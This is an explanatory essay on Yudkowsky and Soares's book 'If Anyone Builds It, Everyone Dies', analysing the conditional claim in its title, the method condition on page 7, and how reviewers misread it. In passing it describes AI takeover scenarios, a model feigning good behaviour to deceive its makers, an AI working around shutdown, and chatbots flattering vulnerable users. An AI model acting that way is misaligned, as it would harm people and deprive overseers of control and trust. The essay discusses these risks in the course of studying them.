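# What "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" claims: the condition in Yudkowsky and Soares's title

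## The book, its title and its stated claim

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a book about the dangers of artificial intelligence by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Little, Brown and Company published it in the United States on 16 September 2025, and the British edition came out two days later, according to MIRI's *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!* (2025). The subtitle is *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All* in the American edition and *The Case Against Superintelligent AI* in the British one. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded and of which Soares is president. Yudkowsky has worked on smarter-than-human AI for more than twenty years, and Soares, who previously worked at Microsoft and Google, has done so for over a decade. The book became a New York Times bestseller, and Vintage scheduled a British paperback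 for September 2026.

### Superintelligence, alignment and "grown, not crafted"

The book is about superintelligence, which Soares defined as an AI "better than the best human at every mental task" in an interview that Mounk published as *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*. In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares write "almost every" and restrict the definition to problems where there is room to do much better than people. This excludes noughts and crosses, for example, because nobody can improve on perfect play. Kraus (2025) points out in his review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, that they are worried about hypothetical systems that would out-reason and out-plan anyone who has ever lived, not existing chatbots.

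Alignment is the task of getting an AI to pursue the aims its makers intend, or aims that are good for people. The two can differ, since a maker may intend something bad. The difference hardly matters yet to Yudkowsky and Soares, because they think nobody knows how to give a superintelligence either kind of aim.

Their reason is the way engineers make modern AI, which they describe as "grown, not crafted". A programmer who writes ordinary software can trace a fault to a line of code and change it. A large language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, begins as billions of random numbers, called weights, which determine the model's output for any input. An automatic procedure called gradient descent compares the output with the right answer in the training data, then shifts every number slightly in the direction that would have made the right answer more likely. After enormous numbers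 of repetitions, the model can hold a conversation. Engineers understand this procedure but mostly don't understand the numbers it produces. As Soares told Mounk, when a chatbot threatens a reporter, there is no setting for threats that someone forgot to turn off.

Researchers can read some of what goes on inside a model, and they are getting better at it. Yudkowsky and Soares draw a comparison with DNA: parents know how to make a baby, and biologists can read its genome, but neither can tell from the genome how the child will behave. Huntington's 2026 review in *Family Medicine*, also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes their short history of the field: "Engineers failed at crafting AI, but eventually succeeded in growing it".

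AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) goes through the book's argument chapter by chapter. Training an AI to succeed at hard tasks tends to produce a system that acts as if it wants things, as a chess engine acts as if it wants to win. Its wants are only loosely connected to what its trainers rewarded, just as evolution favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, yet their descendants invented a sweetener with no energy in it. A superintelligence with such wants would take the resources it could use, and people would die as a side effect, much as orangutans lose their forests to people who bear them no ill will. People would lose any contest with it, although nobody can say in advance how. Nobody would survive the first serious failure to learn from it and try again. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore conclude that governments should agree on a worldwide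 halt to research leading to superintelligence.

Kraus thinks this case is vivid but unproven. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares haven't settled how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, or what would happen in the years before one existed. These objections concern whether the thesis is true. What the thesis claims is a separate and easier question, because Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the thesis down.

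### The thesis sentence

Yudkowsky and Soares state their claim in one sentence on page 7 and repeat it on the book's website: "If any company or group, anywhere on the planet ..." The two phrases beginning "using" and "based on" are called the method condition here. They limit the claim to superintelligence built with techniques and an understanding of AI even remotely like today's.

Not every source quotes the sentence exactly. Kraus gives it as above, and so does *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review*, which a self-described lay reader posted on the web forum LessWrong. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a much more hostile piece, omits the second "remotely", which makes the claim slightly narrower. An understanding of AI some way ahead of today's might not be "like" the present one but still be "remotely like" it, and Yudkowsky and Soares meant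 to cover that case too. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site, omits only a comma. All four versions keep the condition.

The phrase "anything remotely like" in the sentence on page 7 makes the condition broad. It covers larger models, cleverer training schemes and much ordinary progress, so last year's improvements wouldn't exempt a company from the thesis. If researchers one day learned to design an AI's aims deliberately, and understood why the design worked, the sentence wouldn't cover a superintelligence made that way, though Yudkowsky and Soares don't promise that it would be safe.

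Other passages in the book suggest that Yudkowsky and Soares intended the qualifier. In a later chapter on the difficulty of alignment, which Kraus quotes, they write that people cannot meet the challenge "with anything like humanity's current level of knowledge and skill", which is the same limit. Huntington quotes a passage from pages 91 and 92 where they allow that a machine could feel joy and wonder "if we carefully crafted it to have that ability". He takes this as a hint that there may be a way to a safe superintelligence, though one they doubt people have the will to follow. The passage is weaker evidence than he makes it, because it is more about wonder than safety, but in it they do use "crafted" for something that could be done and that growing an AI doesn't do.

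On page 74, Yudkowsky and Soares write that a mature AI's preferences are vanishingly unlikely to match ours, "no matter how it was trained". The quoted phrase refers to growing an AI through training, whether with different data, different rewards or kinder trainers. A machine whose makers had worked out its aims and built them in on purpose would be a different case, although the line can look like a claim about every possible method when read alone.

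Yudkowsky and Soares follow the thesis sentence with "We do not mean that as hyperbole." They regard the claim as the most direct extrapolation from present knowledge, evidence and the conduct of the institutions involved. They therefore mean the claim literally whenever the method condition is met, and the condition is not there to soften it.

### The title, word by word

The "if" makes the title a conditional, which ties a consequence to an event and leaves open whether the event will happen. "If you drink this, you will die" is true of a bottle of cyanide even if nobody ever drinks it. AI Frontiers remarks that Yudkowsky and Soares chose the "if" deliberately, and the last part of the book, on how to prevent the disaster, would make no sense without it. On their website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that "the situation is not hopeless", since superintelligence doesn't exist and people can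 still prevent its creation. They also expect somebody to build it sooner or later unless governments step in. This is a separate belief, based on company plans, the profit motive and the absence of any physical law against superintelligence, and a person could reject that belief and still accept the conditional.

"Anyone" means whoever builds the AI. The book restates it on page 7 as "any company or group, anywhere on the planet", so builders of good character are not exempt. Huntington explains this with the race for the atomic bomb, where it mattered a great deal whether the United States or Nazi Germany won. People who want the responsible company or the democratic country to win the AI race are reasoning in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that benevolent engineers who grow an AI have no more control over what it will want than malevolent ones do, and that taking more care doesn't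 help if nobody understands what the process produces.

The word "anyone" covers all builders, but it doesn't settle whether the warning covers all methods. "Anyone who eats these mushrooms will die" applies to careful and careless eaters alike, yet the speaker may never have considered whether some way of preparing the mushrooms would make them harmless. Read strictly, "anyone" includes a builder a century from now who has solved alignment, so the title implies that everyone dies in that case too. That reading is grammatically correct, which is why a reader can't tell from the title alone which claim Yudkowsky and Soares are making.

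"Builds" in the title means only "brings into existence". The verb is loose, since Yudkowsky and Soares insist that AI is grown, but the book's claim does not depend on the choice of verb.

Only the subtitles identify the "it" in the title, as "Superhuman AI" in America (where the subtitle uses "would" rather than "will") and "Superintelligent AI" in Britain. So "it" means superintelligence as defined above. The term doesn't cover chatbots, image generators or AI that takes people's jobs, whatever harm they may do.

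"Everyone dies" is literal. Soares told Mounk that he meant "literally everybody on the planet dying", not a milder outcome such as mass unemployment, a terrible war, or a world where people survive under the control of machines. The phrase doesn't specify when or how this would happen. The book contains a long story in which an AI called Sable starts a pandemic and eventually takes over the Earth, but Yudkowsky and Soares present it as one path among countless others and stand by only its ending.

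Neither the title nor either subtitle includes the method condition. The publisher's description of Yudkowsky and Soares's book closes by repeating the title's words, again without the condition. The LessWrong reviewer accurately describes the title and British subtitle as a "partial summary" of the thesis. Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, calls the book "unambiguously titled", and he is right about the outcome. But the title can be read in more than one way as to which superintelligences Yudkowsky and Soares mean, and only the book's text settles the question.

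### Three readings

A reader could take the title in any of these ways:

- The conditional reading: superintelligence built with anything remotely like current techniques and present understanding would kill everyone. This is what the authors state on page 7.
- The unqualified reading: any superintelligence, however and whenever somebody builds it, would kill everyone.
- The forecast reading: AI will in fact kill everyone, with no "if" at all.

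The figures below are not Yudkowsky and Soares's and serve only to illustrate the differences. Suppose the future can take one of three courses, each with its own chance of ending in extinction by superintelligence, and that an international halt would change how likely each course is but not how dangerous it is.

| Course of events | Chance of extinction on this course | Chance of this course without a halt | Chance of this course with a halt |
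|---|---|---|---|
| Someone builds superintelligence with current methods | 90% | 80% | 20% |
| Someone builds it after researchers solve alignment | 5% | 5% | 30% |
| Nobody ever builds it | 0% | 15% | 50% |
| Overall risk of extinction | | about 72% | about 20% |

The overall risk is the sum of each course's chance multiplied by its danger. Without a halt, it is 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.7225. With a halt, it is 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.05 + 0.50 × 0 = 0.195.

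The conditional reading concerns only the 90% in the first row of this table. That number is the same with or without a halt, because a treaty that makes people less likely to use current methods doesn't make those methods safer. The forecast reading concerns the bottom row, which falls from 72% to 20% with a halt. Two people could therefore agree about the danger of current methods and still give very different answers to "will AI kill us all?", only because one expects a treaty and the other doesn't. The unqualified reading is false in this example, with or without a halt, because the second row contains a way of building superintelligence that people would probably survive.

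Without the method condition, the short form of the title could be read as the average chance that everyone dies if somebody builds superintelligence by any method. That chance depends on what people do between now and then. Among the futures where somebody builds it, the chance is 0.7225 ÷ 0.85, or 85%, without a halt, and 0.195 ÷ 0.50, or 39%, with one.

Yudkowsky has also made forecasts. Kraus recalls him telling Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that Roose had a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI. That figure belongs in the bottom row because it combines his view of current methods with his view of what companies and governments will do. Someone who accepted all of page 7 could still think it far too high.

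## What the authors say the title means

The publisher wanted the American subtitle to say that superhuman AI "will" kill us all, but Yudkowsky and Soares "fought to have it be would", Soares recalled in Boyd's *When will A.I. want to kill us?* (2025), a December broadcast of the Dallas public television programme *Think*. He explained both "would" and the "if" in the title by saying that the world looks headed for disaster but people can still change course.

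The subtitle they got uses "would," which describes what happens if somebody makes the AI, so it can't be read as a forecast. "Will" would have presented the AI as already on its way. Soares does have a gloomy forecast, but he didn't want it on the cover. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he thinks humanity more likely than not has under ten years left.

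Newport, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, doubts that people in Yudkowsky's circle still mean the "if". He thinks the release of ChatGPT led many of them to stop asking what will happen if we get superintelligence and start asking what will happen when we do. He is partly right, since Yudkowsky and Soares do expect superintelligence unless governments step in. But they wrote the book to get governments to step in, and "when" would have implied that governments couldn't prevent it.

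"Would" doesn't limit the warning to any particular methods, though. Yudkowsky and Soares give the method condition in other places.

### The condition in their own words

Yudkowsky used a version of the condition three years before the book, in *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022). He lists dozens of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, and he limits the list to things resembling the current pathway "or any other pathway we can easily jump to". That last phrase makes the condition broader than the one on page 7, because the claim would still apply to a company that replaced today's methods with another technique it could pick up in a few months.

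MIRI's essay *The Problem* also states the condition. It predicts human extinction if researchers build superintelligence "with anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods", in a sentence that MIRI prints in bold on its website. Rob Bensinger wrote most of the essay, independently of the book, and Yudkowsky and Soares reviewed it. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) also posted it on LessWrong the month before the book came out.

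Soares stated the condition most plainly on 16 October 2025, when Greenberg (2025) opened the interview *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* by asking whether superhuman AI is going to kill us all if we build it. He qualified his answer, saying that if we build it using "anything remotely like modern methods", with anything like today's understanding, then building it "anytime soon would be a death sentence". The words "anytime soon" aren't on page 7, but they don't seem to add a separate condition. The date matters to Soares because he doesn't expect the methods or the understanding to improve much in a few years. On his argument, a superintelligence grown in the same way in 2100 would be just as deadly.

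*I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Yudkowsky and Soares often give "a caveated version of the title" in the book's text. The reviewer liked the book's writing but has a big disagreement with them.

They are less consistent about how certain the outcome is. On page 7 of the book, they write that everyone "will die". *The Problem* calls extinction the "expected outcome", and Soares told Mounk that it was the "most likely outcome", which could mean a chance of 60%. He probably wasn't weakening the claim, because MIRI says its research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% if governments don't respond aggressively and soon. That figure already allows for the chance that nobody builds superintelligence, so the chance of extinction if somebody does build it must also be above 90%.

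Yudkowsky uses chess to explain how someone can be sure of the ending without knowing how it will come about. In the 2023 talk recorded in *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he said that he couldn't predict the moves of Stockfish, a top chess program, because if he could, he would be able to play as well as it does. He could still predict who would win. On the title's blunt wording, he told Albergotti just before publication that people have always been reluctant to sound alarmist, and that someone "just has to say what's actually happening".

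### Why the argument depends on methods

Soares begins by arguing that engineers can do little when an AI misbehaves. When a version of ChatGPT flattered its users too much, he told Greenberg, OpenAI couldn't open it up and turn the flattery down. The company gave the model a written instruction to stop, which largely didn't work. When Elon Musk thought his company's chatbot Grok was too "woke", some retraining led it to call itself MechaHitler.

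MIRI attributes the trouble to the fact that training works on behaviour. Engineers have no procedure for putting a particular goal inside a model, or for checking that the goal is there. Researchers call this the inner alignment problem, and they call the problem of choosing the right goal outer alignment. MIRI thinks engineers are nowhere near being able to give a model a goal they have chosen. People who have read stories about genies tend to worry instead about outer alignment, where the wish is granted but turns out to be a bad one.

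A better method would have to let engineers specify a goal, install it and confirm that it was there. Better tools for reading a model's internals wouldn't be enough, because engineers who reject models with suspicious thoughts may end up with a model whose suspicious thoughts are harder to detect. No separate part of the machine makes it dangerous, since the persistence that gets an AI through a long project would also lead it to work around people who tried to switch it off. Soares told Boyd that understanding was falling further behind. Researchers still couldn't properly interpret the original ChatGPT, he said, and the version of late 2025 was probably at least a hundred times larger.

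Greenberg objected that current training methods seem to be working. Companies train chatbots on examples of good behaviour and on people's ratings of their answers, and GPT-5 behaves far better than GPT-3 did. Soares replied with two theories about ancient humans. They may have cared about having descendants, or they may have cared about other things that happened to lead to descendants, in which case they would invent birth control as soon as they could. Ancient humans would reproduce successfully under either theory, so we can't tell from their success which one is right. Similarly, a helpful chatbot might care about helping people, or it might pursue something that merely coincided with helping people during training.

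An observation multiplies the odds between two theories by the ratio of the probabilities they assign to it. If both theories give good behaviour a 95% chance, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Soares is right about situations that resemble training. But a long record of good behaviour in strange situations should shift the odds somewhat, because the theories make different predictions there, and he agrees that those are the cases to examine.

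Soares looks at chatbots that encouraged people who were losing touch with reality. If you describe such a person to the chatbot and ask what to do, it will recommend telling them to get some sleep. When it is talking to that person, it may tell them they are the chosen one. Soares told Boyd that "knowing is not the same as caring", though he warns that words like "desire" fit an AI about as well as "swim" fits a submarine. He admits to Greenberg that the example isn't clear-cut, because the companies trained these systems on users' approval and may have got the flattery they rewarded.

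A better method would have to produce an AI that cares about what its makers wanted, and keeps caring about it once it is far more capable and has options it never had in training. MIRI can imagine a theory of how an AI's behaviour in training relates to its behaviour afterwards, but says that nobody is close to having one.

Yudkowsky thinks nearly all of the danger comes from engineers being unable to get superintelligence right by trial and error, as people do with most machines. Training requires mistakes that somebody can observe and correct, and if the mistake is that the AI kills everyone, nobody is left to correct it. Engineers therefore have to do all their training on weaker systems and hope the results carry over to the first one strong enough to be lethal, which he calls the "first critical try".

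They may not carry over, because some problems don't arise in weaker systems. An AI can't behave well in order to deceive its makers until it is clever enough to think of it. MIRI compares the usual safety tests to giving someone power in a board game, while they know you are watching, to find out whether they would abuse real power.

No method can give people a second try after extinction, so they would need to understand enough to get the first one right. Science occasionally works this way. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an answer on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Einstein, who worked out general relativity by thinking hard about limited evidence, long before anyone could see its effect on satellite clocks.

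Having only one try also explains why the sentence on page 7 mentions both techniques and understanding. A new technique might let engineers specify an AI's goals, but they would still have only one chance to specify the right ones. Read strictly, the sentence applies only when both conditions hold, so it wouldn't cover a company with a radically new technique but no better understanding. But I doubt Yudkowsky would expect that company to survive.

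Yudkowsky says in *AGI Ruin* that part of the problem would remain under any approach, because nobody could safely tinker with a live, hostile superintelligence to align it.

### Whether anyone could solve alignment

Yudkowsky and Soares think that the alignment problem has a solution. Even in *AGI Ruin*, a very pessimistic essay, Yudkowsky says near the start that he isn't claiming anything is impossible in principle. He thinks we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple ideas that turned out to work.

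For readers who know machine learning, Yudkowsky compares this to the history of activation functions, the small formulas that artificial neurons apply to their inputs. For decades most networks used the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve. Gradient descent works backwards through a network's layers, and at each layer it multiplies the correction by the slope of this curve. The slope is never more than 1/4, so, leaving aside the effect of the weights, ten layers shrink the correction by a factor of at least 4¹⁰, or about a million, and the earliest layers hardly learn. Its replacement, ReLU, is max(x, 0), whose slope is 1 for any positive input and so doesn't shrink the correction. The field took decades to find and adopt this very simple idea. Yudkowsky expects that alignment has robust solutions of this kind, and that we will make our one attempt without them.

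Yudkowsky would accept a powerful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he writes that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". When he calls alignment too hard for us, he means that we aren't on course to meet even this standard.

Yudkowsky and Soares have kept to this position. Yudkowsky told his TED audience that he wasn't calling alignment "unsolvable in principle". On the book's website, *Resources for Chapter 10* calls alignment "a very difficult challenge", and the answer about making humans smarter says alignment doesn't look fundamentally unsolvable. The notice for Harris's podcast episode with both men, *Can We Survive AI?* (2025), is therefore misleading when it says they believe superintelligent AI "would necessarily end humanity".

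But they don't think time alone would be enough. *Upgrading the AI Safety Community*, a discussion on LessWrong, quotes Yudkowsky's guess that even with a hundred years to work, a field made up of today's kind of researcher "picks out a plausible-sounding non-solution and kills everyone". He says in *AGI Ruin* that human science could solve the problem in a century, but there he gives the scientists unlimited retries, which the researchers in his guess don't have. They could spend the whole century working and still be wrong about whether they had solved the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares compare them to alchemists, who were sincere and hard-working and regularly fooled themselves.

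### The halt and what comes after it

Yudkowsky and Soares think that present methods of building superintelligence are lethal in anyone's hands but that better methods are possible, so they want everyone to stop until those methods exist. A permanent ban would make sense if every possible superintelligence were lethal, as would helping good builders win if only careless or wicked ones were dangerous. MIRI wants a halt "until ASI can be made alignable" (ASI is artificial superintelligence), and at the very least until scientists agree that building it won't destroy us. That could easily take several generations of researchers.

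The halt would also apply to companies that advertise their concern for safety. Albergotti reports that Yudkowsky and Soares would close even Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever started after leaving OpenAI.

In 2022 Yudkowsky didn't think people could simply decide not to build dangerous AI, because the necessary chips were everywhere and the algorithms kept improving. If the leading companies held back, weaker groups would build it a little later. The one exception he allowed was if progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide. The halt is meant to bring that about. In his TED talk he called for an international ban on large training runs, with governments tracking every sale of AI chips and willing to risk a war to destroy an unmonitored data centre in a country outside the agreement. He called this his "best bad take" and said he didn't expect it to happen.

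As a more modest first step, MIRI wants governments to build an "off switch", the ability to shut down advanced AI projects quickly if they decide to. Governments would have to find out who has the relevant hardware, confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, and agree on who gives the order. MIRI hopes this will appeal to people who don't support a full ban, because an off switch would also help with smaller accidents. It adds that the switch will only save us if governments use it in time. The book's online resources, which MIRI's Technical Governance Team helped to prepare, include a draft treaty with the legal details.

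Yudkowsky and Soares's favorite suggestion at present for using the time is to make some humans smarter. In their answer on the subject, they imagine researchers a step or two beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann. Such researchers might be good enough at noticing their own mistakes to know when they had really solved alignment. They would already have ordinary human feelings, so nobody would need to work out how to install them. Their job would be to find out how to build a superintelligence deliberately instead of growing one. This is the clearest sign that Yudkowsky and Soares take the method condition seriously, because they are describing a superintelligence they would want somebody to make.

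Human enhancement is also the weakest part of their case. They say they aren't experts in the biotechnology, though researchers have told them about promising approaches. They also say it is very uncertain whether the plan would work. They accept that a small group of enhanced people in charge of superintelligence might try to seize power, so they would want to choose visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly and put them in a well-designed institution. They present enhancement as one option among several and urge governments to explore others.

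The halt wouldn't have to cover every kind of AI. Yudkowsky and Soares say that carefully targeted AI for biotechnology might speed up work on human enhancement, and such a narrow system isn't the "it" of the title. But they don't think enhancement would work alongside the present AI race, because even much smarter researchers would need years or decades to solve alignment, and companies could grow an unaligned superintelligence sooner. They therefore put the shutdown first and are happy to leave the argument over whether governments should subsidise or ban enhancement until afterwards.

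## How reviewers and headlines have read the title

Reviewers often leave out the method condition when they state the book's claim, even when they have understood the argument behind it. Headline writers are more likely to omit the "if". Some people write "AI" where Yudkowsky and Soares mean superintelligence, though a reviewer who does this may correct it later in the review. These are impressions from about twenty reviews, posts and headlines that weren't chosen at random, so we can't use them to estimate what share of readers makes each mistake.

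### Leaving out the methods

Jeremy Williams (2026) writes in *Book review*, a November post on his blog The Earthbound Report, that if superintelligent AI is "ever created", everyone everywhere will die. This is broader than Yudkowsky and Soares's claim, because "ever" includes a superintelligence built in 2300 by a method nobody has thought of yet.

Williams thought the title so hyperbolic that he left a free copy unread until people he respects recommended it. After reading it, he explained clearly why the method matters. Engineers grow AI, he reports, and this makes the resulting minds "intrinsically unknowable". He could easily have inferred the method condition from this, since a different process might produce a mind that people could understand. He didn't, perhaps because "intrinsically" makes our ignorance sound permanent.

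The correction does not affect his main objection. He doubts that a superintelligence would want to consume everything, and he could doubt the same of one that a company built with today's methods. His complaint that Yudkowsky and Soares think the apocalypse is inevitable is weaker, because they think people can prevent it.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of large language models, reviewed the book for the Times Literary Supplement. In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes Marcus's summary of the argument, in which "any AI that is smarter than any human" will inevitably seek to eliminate us. Mowshowitz rewrote this premise to begin "If built with anything like current techniques". Marcus also wished the book had said more about other ways of building AI, including alternatives to large language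 models. Here Marcus partly agrees with the book, because its thesis is limited to AI built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and leaves room for a really different method. That phrase might still cover some of the alternatives he has in mind.

Other reviewers omit the condition but give readers enough to work it out. The reviewer for The Listener, a New Zealand magazine, reports that Yudkowsky wants a moratorium on advanced AI research "until the alignment problem is solved". Readers can infer from "until" that he thinks a safe superintelligence is possible. The reviewer for Arc writes that Yudkowsky and Soares think a benevolent superintelligence might be feasible one day, and credits the point to Émile P. Torres, who made it in a highly critical review of the book.

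Several reviewers state the condition explicitly. Kraus and Ethics Unwrapped quote the thesis sentence, which contains it. In his full review, Mowshowitz rewrites the title with the missing words in brackets, specifying that "it" is superintelligence, built with something close to current techniques under something like present conditions. He would also add "probably" before "dies". Kelsey Piper, in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, puts it more briefly: we all die if tech companies succeed at their "current plans".

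### Writing "AI" for "superintelligence"

A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog opened his review by stating the thesis as a claim about anyone who builds "AI". This was shorthand for superintelligent AI built with roughly the present methods. Taken literally, the claim is already false, since companies have been building AI for decades without killing everyone. When he sets out his objections, he includes both qualifications, asking whether anyone will build superintelligent agents and then whether roughly the present methods of training would make them safe.

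The slip mattered more in an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces in an earlier round-up, *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies* (the second "Anyone" is his error). Joscha Bach, an AI researcher, asked whether any view of AI risk could be more extreme than "if anyone builds AI everyone dies". Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, replied that Yudkowsky and Soares object only to building superintelligence. He said many people he talks to want much more, such as an immediate ban on AI image generators. Bach was judging how extreme the two men are, and leaving out "super" made their position look more extreme than it is.

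Accounts of what Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to do can omit the same word. According to Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, they argue that "all AI research must stop immediately". The Spectator's *The end is nigh* says they ask nuclear powers to track "all AI research" and attack countries that engage in it. But the treaty they propose would shut down research "that could result in superintelligence" (as quoted by Kraus) and would allow narrow AI in biotechnology. A reader of either review could reasonably think Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban medical AI.

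### Headlines without the "if"

In September 2025 The Times ran Tom Whipple's review under the headline "AI — it's going to kill us all", which omits the title's "if" and doesn't specify superintelligent AI. Editors usually write the headlines, so a headline is poor evidence of how the reviewer understood the book. But Whipple found the book's claims credible and could see no way to avoid the outcome, so this headline may fairly reflect his own fears.

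New Scientist ran Jacob Aron's review under the headline "No, AI isn't going to kill us all, despite what this new book says". This is a clearer mistake, because the editors say the book predicts that AI will kill us all, and they leave out the "if" in its title.

The San Francisco Chronicle's headline quoted only the end of the thesis sentence, "Everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die", and left out Yudkowsky and Soares's conditions, which all come earlier in the sentence. The quotation is accurate, but a person who saw only the headline would misunderstand the claim. The Guardian's editors wrote that AI "could" kill us all, which is weaker than what Yudkowsky and Soares believe but doesn't present their warning as a forecast.

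Some writers drop the "if" in the review itself. Reason's reviewer says Yudkowsky and Soares believe that superintelligence will inevitably arrive and kill everyone. The same reviewer then describes their proposals for preventing this, which include limits on powerful chips and an international coalition to destroy rogue data centres. These proposals would make little sense if they thought the outcome was inevitable. In Mowshowitz's paraphrase, Zack Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism and is a member of the trust that helps govern Anthropic, also took the book to present doom as a foregone conclusion.

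Reviewers who replace "if" with "unless" give a better summary. The reviewer for BJGP Life, a website for British family doctors, writes that superintelligent AI is going to kill us all unless we act. The Spectator's reviewer says much the same of current AI development, which leaves out superintelligence but at least hints at the methods used to build it. The "unless" wording makes clear that there is a way out. It also adds a forecast of what will happen if governments do nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares do make that forecast, so the wording is a fair summary of their views as a whole, although it goes further than the title.

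### Levy's case for "will"

Steven Levy had a better reason for dropping the "if", because Yudkowsky and Soares both told him, when he interviewed them for WIRED in September 2025, that they expected superintelligence to kill them personally. He concluded that the American subtitle, "Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All", should say "will" instead of "would", the word they had fought for.

Levy was right about what Yudkowsky and Soares expect, but their expectation depends on a forecast as well as on the title's conditional claim. They forecast that somebody will build superintelligence with current methods while they are alive. If that forecast is wrong, the conditional claim could still be true, just as a doctor who tells a patient that forty cigarettes a day would kill him, and expects him to keep smoking, could still be right about the cigarettes if he quits. Levy's "will" reflects the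 forecast, and he didn't misread the conditional claim.

The choice between "would" and "will" matters less if somebody is almost certain to build superintelligence this way. Levy found the proposals for preventing the disaster even less plausible than the disaster, so the difference probably looked small to him, though it matters much more to anyone who thinks a halt could work.

Two other writers accept something close to the book's claim but not the forecast. Piper agrees that if anyone built a general superintelligence with its own goals, everybody would die, but she guesses that the leading companies' projects will produce systems that are superintelligent only in some respects. The journalist Matthew Yglesias, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said in 2025 that he wasn't a "doomer" because he doubted that superintelligence was imminent. He still endorsed "the conditional claim" that unleashing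 a superintelligence with current levels of understanding would be profoundly dangerous.

Bentham's Bulldog mixes the two claims in his arithmetic. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, goes through the calculation in a long reply. The blogger puts the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%, and offers this against Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty. He lists five ways in which people might escape, and gives each a probability on the assumption that the others have failed:

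| Way of escaping | Chance that it works | Chance that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligence | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training turns out to make it safe | 70% | 30% |
| Researchers invent better alignment methods | 70% | 30% |
| People see an AI misbehave and shut it down in time | 60% | 40% |
| The AI isn't able to defeat humanity | 20% | 80% |

Multiplying the last column gives 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6%. But Yudkowsky and Soares could accept three of these ways to avoid catastrophe without changing their thesis. If nobody builds superintelligence, or people stop in time, or researchers first find a sufficiently different method, the condition on page 7 isn't met. If companies instead carried on with present methods whatever warnings they saw, only ordinary training or the AI's own weakness could prevent catastrophe. On the blogger's figures, the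 chance of catastrophe would then be 0.3 × 0.8, or 24%. That is still far below what Yudkowsky and Soares believe, but about nine times his original 2.6%.

Harms makes a related complaint about counting a possible ban as a reason for calm. He describes MIRI's position as "conditional doom, but also conditional hope" and thinks a single probability of doom hides the hope.

### The case for readers who missed the condition

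The cover doesn't mention the method condition, so a person who has seen only the cover can't be blamed for missing it. Most people who discuss the book are probably in this position. Mowshowitz passes on a reminder from David Karsten, who recommends the book, that most conversations about it will be with people who haven't read it. The publicity doesn't help them much. The British publisher describes plain "AI" as the greatest threat to our existence so far, and artificial superintelligence as "a global suicide bomb".

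Yudkowsky and Soares use the short form themselves. Williams quotes this line from the book: "If anyone anywhere builds superintelligence, everyone everywhere dies." A review that Book Marks (2025) excerpted also remarks on how often they repeat the title's refrain. On the book's website, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares writes of the companies racing to build superintelligence: "If they get there, everyone dies." Here "they" are today's companies, so a reader can infer that the claim is about today's methods. The line that Williams quotes contains no similar clue, and his "ever created" goes only slightly beyond it in summarising it.

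*The title is reasonable* (Raymond Arnold, 2025) quotes at length from the defence of the blunt title on Yudkowsky and Soares's website. They compare themselves to someone who sees a friend about to drink poison and shouts, "Don't drink that! You'll die!" Nobody would stop to add that a genius doctor might conceivably save the friend. The comparison is a good reason for leaving out "probably". It works less well as a reason for leaving out the method condition, because they regard the doctor as a near-miracle but want researchers to spend decades looking for better methods.

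Arnold thinks people who judge a title should do a bit of work to find out what it claims. He calls this title's claim relatively narrow, and points out that someone who expects our understanding of AI to improve dramatically before anyone builds superintelligence doesn't disagree with it, though they may think they do. He concedes that Yudkowsky and Soares are slightly unclear about which techniques count as current, and takes them to mean any method in which engineers grow an AI but can't predict how it will behave.

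A commenter on Arnold's post objected that Yudkowsky and Soares plainly intend the broader claim that, on the current path, superintelligence will kill everyone unless there is a miracle or a long pause, perhaps of more than fifteen years. The commenter accused Arnold of a "motte and bailey", which means making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. Arnold partly accepted this, agreeing that the condition is very hard to meet and that interpretability research at its current pace wouldn't meet it.

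The commenter has a point about the near future. If Yudkowsky and Soares expect the condition to hold for every superintelligence anyone is likely to build in the next decade or two, a reviewer who omits it doesn't mislead readers much about that period. The omission matters more when the reviewer writes "ever", or explains why Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt and when it should end. Reviewers also have less excuse than people who have seen only the title, since the condition is on page 7.

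Arnold wondered whether a title such as "If anyone builds it, everyone loses" would have put off fewer people who worry about AI. That title would be easier to defend because it allows for disasters that some people survive. Like the book's title, it doesn't mention the methods used to build the AI.

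## Whether the condition on methods makes a difference

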